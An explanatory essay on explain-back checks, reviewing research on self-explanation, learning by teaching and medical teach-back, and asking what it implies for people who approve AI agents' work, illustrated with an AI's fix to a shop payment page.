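# Self-explanation and learning by teaching as the basis for explain-back checks

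## What is an explain-back check, and what does it take for granted?

An explain-back check is a request for a person to explain given material in their own words, made to judge or improve their understanding of it. For example, a nurse might ask a patient to describe how they will take a new medicine at home, or a teacher might ask a pupil why a proof needs a certain step. The person has to use their own words because repeating someone else's requires only memory.

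People ask for an explain-back for two purposes. One is to measure what the person understands, perhaps before letting them go ahead with something. The other is to build that understanding. The same question can serve either purpose, and askers often do not say which they have in mind.

Researchers have studied both uses in learning for decades, and the uses now also matter to overseers of AI. An overseer is a person responsible for judging, approving or correcting what an AI system produces, such as a programmer who accepts an AI's change to a website or an official who signs a letter that an AI drafted.

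### Approval without understanding

An overseer can approve work without understanding it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps on their own), distinguishes oversight that requires a person to understand what the agent did from oversight that requires only a yes or a no. Someone "who understands nothing about the output" can supply a yes. In the paper's example, a coding agent asks a person to allow or deny a command, but the person can't realistically work out the consequences in the time available. The paper grants that a one-word approval can also follow real thought, if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. The approval alone therefore doesn't show whether the person understood the work.

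*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combines interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners, found that people who work with these agents understand mostly what they can observe directly, such as the agent's outputs, its changes and the reasoning it displays. They decide whether to give permission using rules of thumb about how much the action affects, how risky it looks, how familiar it is and whether the task suits the agent. These rules are sensible, but a person can apply all of them without knowing what a particular action will do.

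*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who approve many prompts in a row stop paying close attention to them. People are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. One response is to ask for fewer approvals. Because people cannot approve every action in a long chain, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to how risky and reversible the action is. Each approval then covers more work, so it matters more whether the person giving it understands that work. An explain-back check at such a point would require understanding rather than the press of a button, provided that explaining works as the check's users assume.

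### A shop page that waits for the bank

Suppose an online shop's payment page wrongly shows "order placed" as soon as a customer clicks "pay". An AI changes the page so that it waits for the bank's reply first. The overseer has to accept or reject the change, and a colleague asks her to explain it.

She might answer, "The page used to show 'order placed' straight away. Now it waits until the bank has replied." This is true, but it is a restatement, because she could have taken it from the AI's own summary.

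Or she might answer: "Clicking 'pay' only asks the bank for the money. The bank can refuse the card, or the connection can drop. If the page doesn't wait, a customer with a refused card still sees 'order placed', closes the page and waits for a parcel the shop will never send. So the page has to wait for the bank's approval before showing the message."

This second answer gives the reason for the wait and the failure that would occur without it. It also makes a small correction, because "until the bank has said yes" is a stricter condition than "until the bank has replied". If the AI had written code that waits for the reply without checking what it contains, the page would still show "order placed" after a refusal, only a second or two later. An overseer could give the restatement about that faulty code and be correct, because it fits the faulty version as well as the working one.

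A published scoring scheme draws the line in nearly the same place. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, needed to grade explanations for a trial in which novice programmers had to explain AI-written code before using it. Their program let students enrol in courses, and it had to wait for a database to confirm each enrolment before showing it on the screen. The scheme runs from 1 to 5:

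- An answer at level 1 describes only what anyone can see: clicking the button adds the course to the list.
- At level 2 the student names the function that sends the course to the database and then changes the screen. The parts and their order are right and the vocabulary is technical, but there is still no reason.
- At level 3, the pass mark, the student explains that waiting for the confirmation keeps the screen from disagreeing with the database.
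- Levels 4 and 5 go to students who also discuss how the code copes when something fails.

A student could produce a Level 2 explanation by reading the code aloud from top to bottom, but it sounds like expertise, so a busy colleague might well let it pass.

### What understanding adds to repeating

Understanding the change to the shop page therefore means being able to infer, predict and repair, as well as repeat an explanation. The overseer infers when she concludes something that nobody told her, for example that the confirmation email should also wait for the bank. She predicts when she can say that, if the bank takes thirty seconds, the customer will see a page that seems frozen and will probably be tempted to click "pay" again. If a colleague removes the wait next year to make the page faster, and customers begin to complain about missing parcels, she can help repair the page because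 she knows where to look.

She relies on what psychologists call a mental model, an inner picture of how the parts of a system work together that a person uses to predict what the system will do. Hers includes a customer, a page, a bank and the messages that pass between them. With that picture she can work through cases that no one has described to her. Someone who has only memorised the summary can repeat its sentence about waiting but can't answer a different question.

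The usual way to test for understanding is therefore to change the question. Transfer means using what one has learned on a problthat differs from those one studied. A colleague could show the overseer a hotel's booking page that displays "room reserved" before the hotel has confirmed the room, and ask her what might go wrong. The sentence about the bank doesn't mention hotels, so if she sees the fault, she has carried over the relation between a message and the event it reports.

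### Teach-back in medicine

Explain-back checks for AI are a new use of an older practice. The Open University's *Innovating Pedagogy 2016* traces "teachback" to Gordon Pask, an educational technologist who developed a theory of learning through conversation in the 1970s. In teachback, an expert explains something to a learner, who then explains it back. For example, a mechanic might describe the four strokes of a car engine to an apprentice. If the apprentice explains them back incorrectly, the mechanic explains again, and they continue until they agree.

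Medicine adopted a version of this called "teach-back", in which clinicians ask patients to repeat instructions in their own words, correct what is wrong and ask again. Patients tend to answer "yes" to "Do you understand?" whether they do or not, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which publishes guidance on the method. AHRQ warns that patients who parrot the clinician's words may not have understood them. It also recommends a companion method called "show-me", because many patients who correctly state how much medicine they will take, and when, still make mistakes when asked to demonstrate the dose. A check that consists only of talk can miss such mistakes, whether by a parent using a syringe or, presumably, by an overseer using a payment page.

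*Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) describes teach-back as a tool for improving the clinician's communication, and writers on the method insist that it does not test the patient. If the patient answers poorly, the clinician explains again in a different way. In AI oversight, an overseer who cannot explain a change may likewise have been given only a bad summary, though they may also have been careless.

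*Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. The clearest benefit of teach-back was that parents measured their children's medicine more accurately. The reviewers had moderate certainty in this finding, but low certainty about gains in parents' knowledge of medicines.

Even the better result is hard to interpret, because most of the trials combined teach-back with other aids, such as picture instructions, plain language and standard dosing syringes, and any of these could have produced the improvement. One trial came closer to isolating the effect of explaining. It gave 85 caregivers advice with visual aids on how much toothpaste to use for a small child, and added teach-back for about half of them. The two groups did not differ significantly in how far they strayed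 from the recommended amount. This is weak evidence, since the trial was small and the right amount of toothpaste leaves little to explain. But Şenol and colleagues also cite a recent meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier trials with adults and found no consistent effect on what patients knew. Teach-back is widely used, but it remains unclear how much the explaining contributes.

### Two assumptions about explaining

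AHRQ's guidance sheet *Tool: Teach-Back* tells clinicians that the only way to be sure a patient has understood is to hear the patient teach the information back. The next sentence adds that the process "also solidifies the information". These are two separate assumptions, that an explanation reveals understanding the person already has and that producing it creates understanding the person did not have before. The Open University report also combines them, calling teachback a way to understand a topic "and to show that you have understood it".

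Both can be true at once, and in some cases neither is, as when a fluent restatement neither shows understanding nor adds to it. They differ in what they imply about someone who never has to explain. Suppose two equally able overseers, Ana and Ben, have read the same change to the shop page with equal care. A colleague asks Ana to explain the change, but nobody asks Ben to.

If explaining only reveals understanding, Ben understands the change just as well as Ana does. The only difference is that the colleague knows more about Ana than about Ben. If both were given the hotel problem the next day, they should do equally well.

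If explaining creates understanding, Ben now understands less than Ana, although the two were level that morning, and he should do worse on the hotel problem. Ana's good answer would then show what she understood after working out an explanation. She may have understood much less a minute earlier, when she was about to click "approve".

Whether explaining only reveals understanding or also creates it matters to a manager who wants to save time by checking a sample of approvals. Suppose the manager picks one approval in ten at random, asks for an explanation just before the overseer approves, and receives a good one in 60 percent of cases. If explaining only reveals understanding, and the manager can tell good explanations from bad, overseers understood about 60 percent of the other approvals too. If explaining also creates understanding, the figure for the other approvals is lower by an unknown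 amount, because those overseers didn't have the benefit of explaining. A check that only reveals understanding can also be done after the approval, but one that is supposed to create understanding has to come before it so that the overseer can use that understanding in the decision.

### How an experiment can tell them apart

Researchers compare groups because the same person can't study a change for the first time twice, once explaining it and once not. They randomly assign people either to explain or to do something else, such as reread the material. With enough people, random assignment spreads ability and prior knowledge about evenly across the groups. Many researchers also give a pretest before the study period to measure what people already know. Afterwards, everyone takes the same posttest. If the people who explained score higher, explaining probably caused the difference, as long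 as both groups spent the same time on the material. Otherwise the extra time could be the cause.

Much of the evidence of this type concerns the self-explanation effect, the finding that people who explain material to themselves while studying tend to learn more. Experiments on this effect test whether explaining creates understanding. To find out whether it also reveals understanding, researchers have to check whether people who explain well also do well on a separate test of prediction, repair or transfer.

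Studies use different tests with different scales, so researchers convert their results into an effect size, written $d$ (or $g$, a version with a correction for small samples). It is the difference between the two group averages, divided by the spread of individual scores, which statisticians measure as the standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of those who explained} - \text{average of those who did not}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

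Say the people who explained average 60 points on a posttest, the others average 50, and the standard deviation is 20 points. Then $d = (60 - 50)/20 = 0.5$. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average person who explained outscores about 69 percent of those who did not. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. A $d$ of 0.2 corresponds to about 58 percent, and a $d$ of 0.8 to about 79 percent.

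With a $d$ of 0.5, the two groups still overlap a great deal. If one person who explained and one who did not are picked at random, the one who explained scores higher only about 64 percent of the time. Nor does a $d$ of 0.5 mean that 69 percent of people benefited. Its meaning also depends on what the posttest measured. If people only had to repeat the material, it means that overseers got better at reciting the sentence about the bank. On a test of repair, the same $d$ would mean that more of them could find the missing wait.

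## Do people who explain material to themselves learn more?

On average they do, though how much more depends on what the learners they are compared with did with the same time. The idea dates from 1989, when Michelene Chi, a psychologist then at the University of Pittsburgh, and four colleagues published a study of eight students learning physics. They invited all eight to comment aloud as they studied, but did not require it, and then looked at how the students who did well had studied. The study was not an experiment with two groups.

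### Eight students and three worked examples

A worked example is a problem printed with its solution. In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues noted that worked examples in textbooks list the steps but leave out most of the reasons. In one of the examples they used, a block hangs from strings that meet in a knot, and the reader is supposed to treat the knot as "the body" without being told why. The reason is that all the strings pull on the knot, and since it isn't moving, the pulls must cancel out, which gives an equation to solve. A reader who never works this out can still copy the solution, but only for a problem that looks much the same.

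The students answered a campus advertisement. None had taken college physics, and the researchers chose students with a range of grades. Each spent between 8 and 29 hours in the laboratory over several weeks, working through the background chapters of a textbook and then the chapter on Newton's laws of motion. They had to answer questions on that chapter correctly before they could go on to its three worked examples. Finally, they solved 19 problems. Twelve resembled the examples, and the other seven came from the end of the chapter and used the same laws in less familiar settings.

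Only then did the researchers divide the students into a stronger four, who averaged 82 percent on the problems, and a weaker four, who averaged 46 percent. The two groups had studied the examples very differently. The stronger students had given 15.3 explanations per example and the weaker ones 2.8, according to the summary in a later paper by Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*. (An early report of the study has slightly higher totals, 15.9 and 4.3, which include comments that only describe the diagram.)

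A comment counted as an explanation only if it said something substantive about the physics. One comment that counted came from a student who read that the body stays at rest under three forces and concluded that the forces must cancel out, since otherwise it would move. Another student read a line listing all the forces on the body and remarked, "There are no more forces", which was a paraphrase and did not count.

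The stronger students said far more than the others while studying the examples. While solving problems, the two groups talked about equally, with 141 and 122 lines of transcript per problem, so the stronger students were not simply more talkative.

Before explaining the examples, all eight students had stated Newton's three laws in their own words. The researchers broke the laws into 12 components, such as the point that the second law concerns all the forces on a body, not just one. Each group had mentioned an average of 5.5 components. While explaining the examples, the stronger students added an average of 3 components they had left out before, and the weaker students added 0.25. Three of the four stronger students picked up the point about "all the forces" in this way.

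This may well be learning in progress, but the researchers didn't retest the students on the laws after the examples. They identified the extra components from the students' explanations, so they missed anything a student worked out silently.

The stronger students also noticed more often that they didn't understand something. They said so 9.3 times per example, compared with 1.1 times for the weaker students. At the line about the knot, three of the four stronger students said they didn't follow, but none of the four weaker students said so. The stronger students also asked narrower questions, such as whether gravity would accelerate the block, and when they said they were confused, they usually tried to explain the point right away. The weaker students tended to ask questions like "what should you do here?", which don't identify anything specific to work out.

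### Sign or cause?

Chi and colleagues treated students' explanations as both a sign of understanding and a cause of it. They called students' comments on an example the most direct way to assess whether the students understood it, and they wrote that explaining had made the students' grasp of Newton's laws more complete. AHRQ's guidance on teach-back makes the same two assumptions.

The study can't show whether explaining helped the stronger students learn. They may have explained more because they were already following the example better and so had more to say. Or a third factor, such as general ability or interest in physics, may have produced both the explanations and the scores. Ability is a serious candidate because the researchers had set out to recruit students who differed in it.

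The stronger and weaker students both scored 5.5 on Newton's laws, so the stronger students did not start out knowing the laws better. They may have had other advantages, such as being much quicker at algebra.

The study also had only eight students. The correlation between how many explanations a student gave and how well they solved the problems modelled on the examples was 0.76, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With so few students, this is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95. Each of the four stronger students also makes up a quarter of the evidence about that group, and one of them explained rather little while studying the examples and did most of their explaining later, while solving problems.

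More students would narrow that range but would not show the direction of causation. Other laboratories soon found the same correlation among people learning to program, studying a manual on electricity and magnetism, and solving algebra word problems. The Pittsburgh result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but these studies don't show whether a weaker student would have done better by explaining more.

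Chi and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the extra components of Newton's laws were new to the students, or whether the examples had only reminded the students of components they already knew.

### Asking pupils to explain

In their 1994 experiment, Chi and colleagues tested whether explaining helps people learn or is just a habit of good students, by getting pupils to explain who might not have done so on their own. The experiment involved 24 eighth-grade pupils (aged about 13 or 14), none of whom had taken a biology course.

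The pupils read a passage of 101 sentences about the human circulatory system, with each sentence on its own sheet of paper. Fourteen had to explain after every sentence what it meant to them, while the other ten read the passage twice instead. Everyone took one test before reading and another afterward, and they could look back at the passage during the second test.

The questions came in four kinds. The easiest had answers that a pupil could find in a single sentence, such as what haemoglobin transports. Others needed two or more sentences put together. The two hardest kinds went beyond the passage. One asked why a hole in the septum, the wall that divides the heart, would make the body's supply of oxygen less efficient. Another asked how a snake bite on the ankle can kill quickly if the venom only paralyses muscles. (The heart is a muscle, and the blood carries the venom to it.)

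The pupils who explained improved by 32 percentage points, and those who read twice improved by 22. On the two hardest kinds of question, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. So explaining helped pupils answer questions that required inference, as well as find facts in the text.

The overall difference is an effect size of about 0.9, measured against the spread in how much individual pupils improved. That is large, but with 24 pupils the margin of error runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.8. The explainers had slightly higher scores on a school achievement test, 87 percent against 83, but their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

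Chi and colleagues also reconstructed each pupil's mental model of the circulation. Blood makes two loops, one from the heart to the lungs and back and one from the heart to the rest of the body and back, but many pupils began by thinking it makes a single loop from the heart to the body and back. After reading, 8 of the 14 explainers had the full, correct model, compared with 2 of the 9 other pupils who had not started with it. This is consistent with the test scores, but the groups were very small, and chance alone would give the explainers a lead that large about one time in nine.

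### Counting inferences

The researchers then analyzed the group of explainers on its own, counting only comments that added something to the text. They did not count comments that restated a sentence, swapped one word for another, such as "carry" for "transport", or combined what two sentences already said.

For example, one pupil read that the septum divides the heart in two, with one side pumping blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body. She said that the septum keeps the blood from getting mixed up, which counted as an inference because the passage had not mentioned mixing. By the same rule, an overseer would score a point for working out that a customer might wait for a parcel that never comes, but not for saying that the shop page "waits until the bank has replied".

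This rule leaves room for judgement, and the first coder relied partly on a sense of whether the pupil had produced new knowledge. A second member of the team therefore recoded all the transcripts in much smaller units, which took 200 hours, and found the same overall pattern.

Four pupils who explained a lot averaged 87 inferences each, 61 of them correct, while four who explained little averaged 29, with 14 correct. The first group improved by 38 points and the second by 27. The gap was wider on the hardest questions, where they improved by 33 and 17 points. All four pupils in the first group ended with the correct picture of the circulation, compared with one in the second. During the final test, the first group looked back at the passage for 2 of the 54 questions and the second for 11.

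Chi and colleagues concluded that the more students explain, the more deeply they understand, but their comparison of these eight pupils has the same weakness as the physics study. The researchers asked all eight to explain and did not control how many inferences each one made. A pupil who understood the passage better would have found more to infer. The comparison between the 14 explainers and the 10 who read twice is much better evidence that explaining causes learning, though it also has a problem.

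### Twice as long with the text

The pupils who explained the passage spent 2 hours and 5 minutes on it on average, while those who read it twice spent 1 hour and 6 minutes. The researchers had meant the two groups to study for about the same time. After timing some pilot pupils, they had expected two readings to take roughly as long as one explanation.

The explainers may have learned more because they explained, or because they studied for nearly twice as long. The pupils who read the text twice gained more per hour, about 20 points compared with 15 for the explainers. This comparison favors the readers, since people usually learn more in their first hour with a text than in their second. Still, we can learn little from the raw gains about whether explaining was a good use of the extra hour.

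Longer study may also have helped the explainers by spacing out their learning. Some pupils needed two sessions, at least a week apart, to get through the passage, and Bisra (2020) points out in *Inducing self-explanation* that people generally remember more when they spread their study over several days.

The two groups also differed in the questions they were asked, as well as in explaining and time. At 22 points in the passage, the experimenter also asked the explainers directly what a part of the circulatory system was for, and asked them to clarify vague answers. The pupils who read twice got no such questions. Many of the hardest test questions depended on knowing what a part was for, so the experimenter had in effect pointed the explainers towards what would matter in the test.

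The four stronger physics students had also studied longer, spending 13 minutes on each example while the four weaker students spent 7.4. Chi and colleagues replied at the time that "they studied longer" is a shallow explanation, because how the students used the time is what matters. That's a fair point, since a person can stare at a page for an hour and learn nothing. But it doesn't show that explaining is a better use of the time than something else a sensible student might do. Testing that requires a different comparison group.

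If the benefit of self-explanation comes mostly from the extra time, an explain-back check may still work, because it makes people slow down. But its designer could get the same result in other ways, such as having the overseer try out the change for ten minutes.

### The same time spent on practice

McEldoon (2011), in *Self-Explanation Worth the While*, raised the objection that explaining takes extra time, so researchers have to test it against other uses of that time. She and two colleagues did so with schoolchildren learning mathematical equivalence, the idea that the two sides of an equals sign have the same value. Many children read the sign as an instruction to write the answer, so they fill the blank in 3 + 4 = __ + 2 with 7.

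*The Effects of Self-Explanation and Practice on Strategy Use* (McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, 2011) describes an experiment with 75 pupils in the second to fourth grades. All of them received some teaching and then solved problems in one of three groups. The first group solved a set of problems and explained as they went. The second solved the same number of problems without explaining, and so finished sooner. The third also didn't explain, but solved extra problems to fill the time.

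Comparing the explainers with pupils who solved the same number of problems shows whether adding explaining to a lesson helps. The comparison with pupils who did extra problems shows whether explaining helps more than extra practice, which a teacher with a fixed forty minutes needs to know.

*Is self-explanation worth the time* (McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, 2012) compared pupils who explained with pupils who spent the same time on extra problems. In Bisra's summary, the two groups did about equally well across a range of problems and types of test. The paper itself concluded that explaining had some small benefits of its own, and that the field should give more attention to how it compares with other uses of time.

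The small size of the groups weakens this evidence against explaining. If the 75 pupils were divided evenly, each group had 25. Even if explaining were better than extra practice by an effect size of 0.4, a worthwhile gain, an experiment with groups of 25 would fail to find a statistically significant difference about two times in three. The result does rule out a very large advantage over practice, at least for children doing this kind of arithmetic.

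Practice is also much harder to improve on than rereading, because a child solving an equation is already using the idea, while a pupil rereading a passage may be doing very little. So it isn't surprising that explaining looked better in the biology experiment than in this one.

### Sixty-nine comparisons pooled

Researchers can't tell from single experiments of this size how large the benefit usually is, so they have pooled the results. A meta-analysis by Bisra and four colleagues, first published in 2018, combined 69 comparisons covering 5,917 participants. Each compared people who were directed or prompted to explain the material to themselves with people who were not.

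The average effect size was $g = 0.55$, with a margin of error from 0.45 to 0.65. The average person who explained would outscore about 71 percent of those who did not. About 90 percent of the experiments assigned people to groups at random, so unlike the physics study, they can show that asking people to explain tends to make them learn more.

The results varied a lot, however, and Bisra estimated that about 65 percent of the variation between experiments came from something other than chance in who took part. Much of what differed was how the other group spent its time:

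| What the comparison group did | Number of comparisons | Effect size ($g$) |
|---|---|---|
| Studied the material with nothing added | 41 | 0.67 |
| Received ready-made explanations | 6 | 0.35 |
| Used another study technique | 7 | 0.30 |
| A mixture of these | 15 | 0.46 |

Most of the experiments compared explaining with no specific alternative activity, and the effects were largest in these. Explaining still had an advantage over other study techniques, but it was less than half as large. People who explained the material to themselves also learned more than people who were given ready-made explanations. Since both groups ended up with an explanation, this suggests that some of the benefit comes from producing it, although there were only six such comparisons.

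The same pattern probably explains why six comparisons from East Asia had an average effect size of 1.19, more than twice that of the comparisons from North America or Europe. Bisra noticed that in nearly all six, people studied a text and the comparison group got neither ready-made explanations nor another technique. Both features tended to go with large effects. She also suggested that the students in East Asia might have been less inclined to explain things to themselves unprompted, in which case a prompt would make more difference.

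In 47 of the 69 pooled comparisons, the researchers did not report whether the two groups studied for the same length of time. In 16, the explainers took longer, and the effect size was 0.72. The groups took about the same time in only five comparisons, which included 291 people in all. The effect size in those five was 0.41, with a margin of error from 0.17 to 0.65.

Bisra thinks explaining is an efficient use of time, but that some experiments make it look more efficient than it is because they didn't control for time. That seems right to me, at least for the averages.

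The difference between 0.72 and 0.41 was not statistically significant, but one of the two figures was based on only five comparisons, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

A second meta-analysis, by Rittle-Johnson and others, covered only mathematics. Bisra cites it as finding a small to moderate effect. Explaining helped pupils carry out procedures, understand the ideas behind them and adapt them to new problems. The effect was about the same whether or not the experimenters had kept study time equal, which is some evidence that extra time doesn't account for all of the benefit. However, the experiment with extra practice problems suggests that explaining has less of an advantage over a good alternative.

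### Missing studies

A pooled average can mislead if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Bisra checked for this in two ways. It would take 6,028 unpublished experiments with no effect to make the overall result statistically nonsignificant, and 274 to pull the average below 0.1.

It is hard to believe that 274 such experiments went unpublished, so the benefit is very probably real. But both checks measure what it would take to eliminate or nearly eliminate the effect, and far fewer missing experiments could still have inflated it. If there were one unpublished experiment with no effect for every published comparison, and all carried equal weight, the true average would be about 0.27. Neither check tests whether smaller experiments show larger effects, a common sign of selective publication.

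Bisra, whose meta-analysis had found a clear average benefit from self-explanation, later ran an online experiment with 126 people reading short passages. Those who received general prompts to explain did better on short-answer questions than those who received no prompts. But she found no difference between the groups when people had to write down everything they remembered.

### Later tests and real classrooms

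Most of the evidence on mathematics comes from tests that pupils took straight after explaining. The meta-analysis of mathematics experiments found much less evidence that the benefit lasts, or that it appears in ordinary classrooms, where a teacher can't ask each pupil for an explanation after every line. The biology pupils took their final test at least a week after reading, which is encouraging, but they had the passage in front of them during the test.

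There is also little evidence about people at work. Of the 69 comparisons that Bisra pooled, 42 involved undergraduates and 23 involved schoolchildren. The remaining four, with 304 people, involved students on professional courses. The average effect size in those four was 0.68, but the confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 1.25, so the benefit could be slight or very large.

Few of these experiments tested whether the benefit lasts, and how much that matters depends on what an overseer needs the understanding for. An hour is enough if she explains the change to the shop page and then decides whether to approve it. But if she has to repair the page next year, after a colleague has removed the wait, the benefit needs to last much longer.

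## How can producing an explanation create understanding, and when does it mislead?

People who explain a passage get the same information as people who only read it, so if the explainers learn more, the gain must come from something they do while producing the explanation. Psychologists have proposed four main accounts of what that is. The accounts overlap and may all be true, but they predict gains in different circumstances, and one also predicts harm.

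### Filling gaps by inference

The simplest account is that people who explain a text have to fill in what it leaves out. For example, one pupil had read only that a wall called the septum divides the heart, and where each side pumps its blood. She inferred that the septum keeps the blood on the two sides from mixing, presumably because she knew from everyday life that walls keep things apart.

Blood going to the lungs is low in oxygen, and blood coming back is rich in it. If the two mixed, the body would receive blood with less oxygen than the lungs had supplied. So a pupil who has worked out that the septum keeps them apart can also work out why a hole in it is harmful, which was one of the hardest questions on the test. A pupil who has memorised only that the septum divides the heart has to make both inferences during the test.

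If this account is right, explaining should help most with questions the text doesn't answer directly. The 1994 biology experiment gives that prediction only weak support, because the explainers led by about 10 points both on the hardest questions and overall. An experiment with science texts found a clearer difference between question types. Students who could look at the text during the test did better on questions about what it said, while students who had explained during reading did better on questions that required inference.

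The account also predicts that explaining helps little when the text leaves nothing out. Gerjets, Scheiter and Catrambone (2006) gave college students worked examples in probability with the explanations already printed, and prompted some of the students to explain the examples themselves. The prompted students did worse on new problems than the others, and the researchers attributed this to redundancy. The same could happen to an overseer whose AI has already written that customers with refused cards would otherwise see "order placed". A colleague who wanted her to make an inference would have to ask about something the AI left out.

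### Repairing a faulty mental model

Filling gaps works well if the reader's existing beliefs are right, but many of the biology pupils began with the wrong picture of how blood circulates. In *Self-Explaining* (2000), Chi argued that explaining a sentence also leads readers to compare it with their own mental model, which they can repair when the two don't fit.

Suppose a pupil believes that blood travels in a single loop from the heart to the body and back. She then reads that one side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs. If she is reading silently, she may see no conflict with her belief, because the lungs are part of the body. If she has to explain the sentence, she might say that the lungs are the blood's first stop on its way to the arms and legs. This explanation is wrong, but it is specific enough to give her a chance to notice the contradiction when she later reads that blood returns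 from the lungs to the heart, and to add the second loop.

This is why Chi thought that even wrong explanations can help, provided the person keeps reading. The 1994 figures are at least compatible with this idea. The four pupils who explained a lot made about 26 incorrect inferences each, compared with 15 for the four who explained little, and they still learned more. But they also made over four times as many correct inferences, which may have made up for the wrong ones even if those were useless or slightly harmful.

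Learners also have to notice a contradiction before they can repair a mistaken model. A pupil who stops reading after the first sentence keeps her single-loop model and now has a reason to believe it.

Even a prompt correction may not be enough when people explain their own answers rather than a correct text. Siegler (1995) studied five-year-olds learning that spreading out a row of objects doesn't change how many there are. Some children tried each problem and then explained the correct solution. Others explained their own solution, which was often wrong, before hearing whether it was right. A third group heard whether they were right but explained nothing. The children who explained correct solutions solved substantially more new problems than those who explained their own, who did no better than the children who explained nothing. Chi's argument therefore probably holds for people who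 misread a sound source and keep reading it, but it is much less convincing for people who defend their own mistakes.

The best question to ask should depend on whether a learner needs to fill gaps or repair a mental model. Nokes, Hausmann and colleagues (2011) gave high-school students worked examples in physics with one of two kinds of prompt. One kind led students to supply what a step had left out. The other asked what new information each step gave them, to get them to revise their existing beliefs. Students who filled the gaps were better at using the procedures on new problems. The researchers thought this was because the examples left out the reasons for their steps and few of the students had misconceptions to repair. They did not test understanding of the concepts, which the other prompts might have improved more.

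### Selecting, organising and integrating

Generative learning is a more general theory that covers both inference and repair. Merlin Wittrock, an educational psychologist, proposed in the 1970s that people understand material by generating connections within it and between it and what they already know. Logan Fiorella and Richard Mayer describe three steps in *Learning as a Generative Activity* (2015). Learners select the information that matters, organise it into a structure, and integrate it with their existing knowledge. An overseer reading the change to the shop page might pick out the line that waits for the bank, place it between the click and the "order placed" message, and connect it with a time when a shop refused her card.

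Fiorella and Mayer list eight activities that can set off the three steps in this theory, including explaining, drawing, summarising, testing oneself and teaching. The theory therefore predicts that explaining will work better than plain reading, but not that it will work better than drawing a good diagram.

Nobody can watch a person select or integrate, so researchers who want to test the theory need something they can observe. Chi and Wylie (2014), in *The ICAP Framework*, sort learning activities by what the learner visibly does. The name comes from the four modes in their scheme: interactive, constructive, active and passive. For someone reading a text, they look like this:

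| Mode | What the reader does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Takes the text in | Reads silently |
| Active | Does something with the text but adds nothing to it | Underlines, or copies sentences |
| Constructive | Produces ideas that go beyond the text | Explains it, or draws a map of its concepts |
| Interactive | Develops ideas in dialogue | Asks and answers questions with a partner |

Chi and Wylie predict that people learn more in each mode than in the one above it in the table. They classify an activity by what the person produces, not by what the teacher asked for. If a student is asked to explain a sentence but repeats it word for word, the activity counts only as active.

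ICAP's ranking fits the pooled experiments on self-explanation, in which explaining beat plain study by much more than it beat other study techniques. Many of those techniques, such as drawing concept maps, are also constructive, so ICAP predicts only a small difference between them and explaining.

However, visible behaviour is an imperfect guide to thought. Chi and Wylie accept that someone who sits and listens may be thinking hard. The post *A Step Forward or a Step Back in Overcoming the Research-Practice Gap* goes further and calls it problematic to assume that teachers and researchers can infer from students' behaviour whether they are likely to learn.

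In one experiment, 161 undergraduates were randomly assigned to one of the four modes while they studied a text about theories of decision-making. The passive readers did best on the later tests, followed by the active, interactive and constructive groups, which is nearly the reverse of the predicted order. Other measurements suggested that the more demanding tasks had overloaded the students. A single experiment can't overturn a ranking that many others support, but this one shows that a constructive task can take up effort that the reader needs to understand the text.

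### Searching for a broad pattern

The three accounts so far would apply to many activities besides explaining. Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo, psychologists then at Berkeley, looked for an effect specific to answering "why?". They started from a philosophical theory that explaining something means showing that it is an instance of a general pattern. For example, a driver who blames a skid on an icy road relies on the general fact that tyres grip ice badly. If this theory is right, trying to explain something should lead people to look for patterns and to prefer those that cover more cases.

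Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, tested this with drawings of eight alien robots, four called "glorps" and four called "drents". An obvious rule, that glorps have square bodies and drents have round ones, was right for six of the eight. A less obvious rule, that glorps' feet are pointed at the bottom and drents' feet are flat, was right for all eight, though each robot's feet had a different shape.

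In the first experiment, 150 people saw each robot for 50 seconds. Half of them typed an explanation of why it might be a glorp or a drent, and the other half typed a description of it. Afterwards, 26 of the 75 explainers reported the rule about feet, compared with 6 of the 75 describers. More describers than explainers settled for the rule about bodies (40 to 14). The describers had noticed the feet, since they mentioned them more often than the explainers did while studying. But they wrote about specific shapes, such as triangles and L-shapes, while the explainers more often used general terms such as "pointy". The explainers were also better at sorting new robots with unfamiliar feet, a task that required the general idea.

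This result is hard to attribute to filling gaps from prior knowledge or repairing an old mental model, because participants had no prior beliefs about glorps. Describing might have held people back, though, so Williams and Lombrozo changed the comparison. In a second experiment, 120 people explained and another 120 said aloud whatever they were thinking. The rule about feet was found by 48 of the explainers and 16 of those who thought aloud. In a third, 120 students looked at all eight robots for two minutes, either explaining them or studying however they liked. Seventeen explainers found the rule, compared with eight of the other students.

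Asking people to explain probably changed how they searched more than whether they expected to find a rule. In the first experiment, the describers reported a rule of either kind about as often as the explainers did, 46 times against 40. In the third experiment, the two groups of students gave similar estimates of how likely it was that a single feature separated all the robots.

Asking people to explain makes them more likely to find a pattern, but most explainers still missed the better rule in all three experiments.

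On this account, explaining the shop page helps an overseer with the hotel's booking page because she has stopped thinking about the bank in particular and found a broader pattern, that a page shouldn't announce an event before it has happened.

### Forcing a pattern onto exceptions

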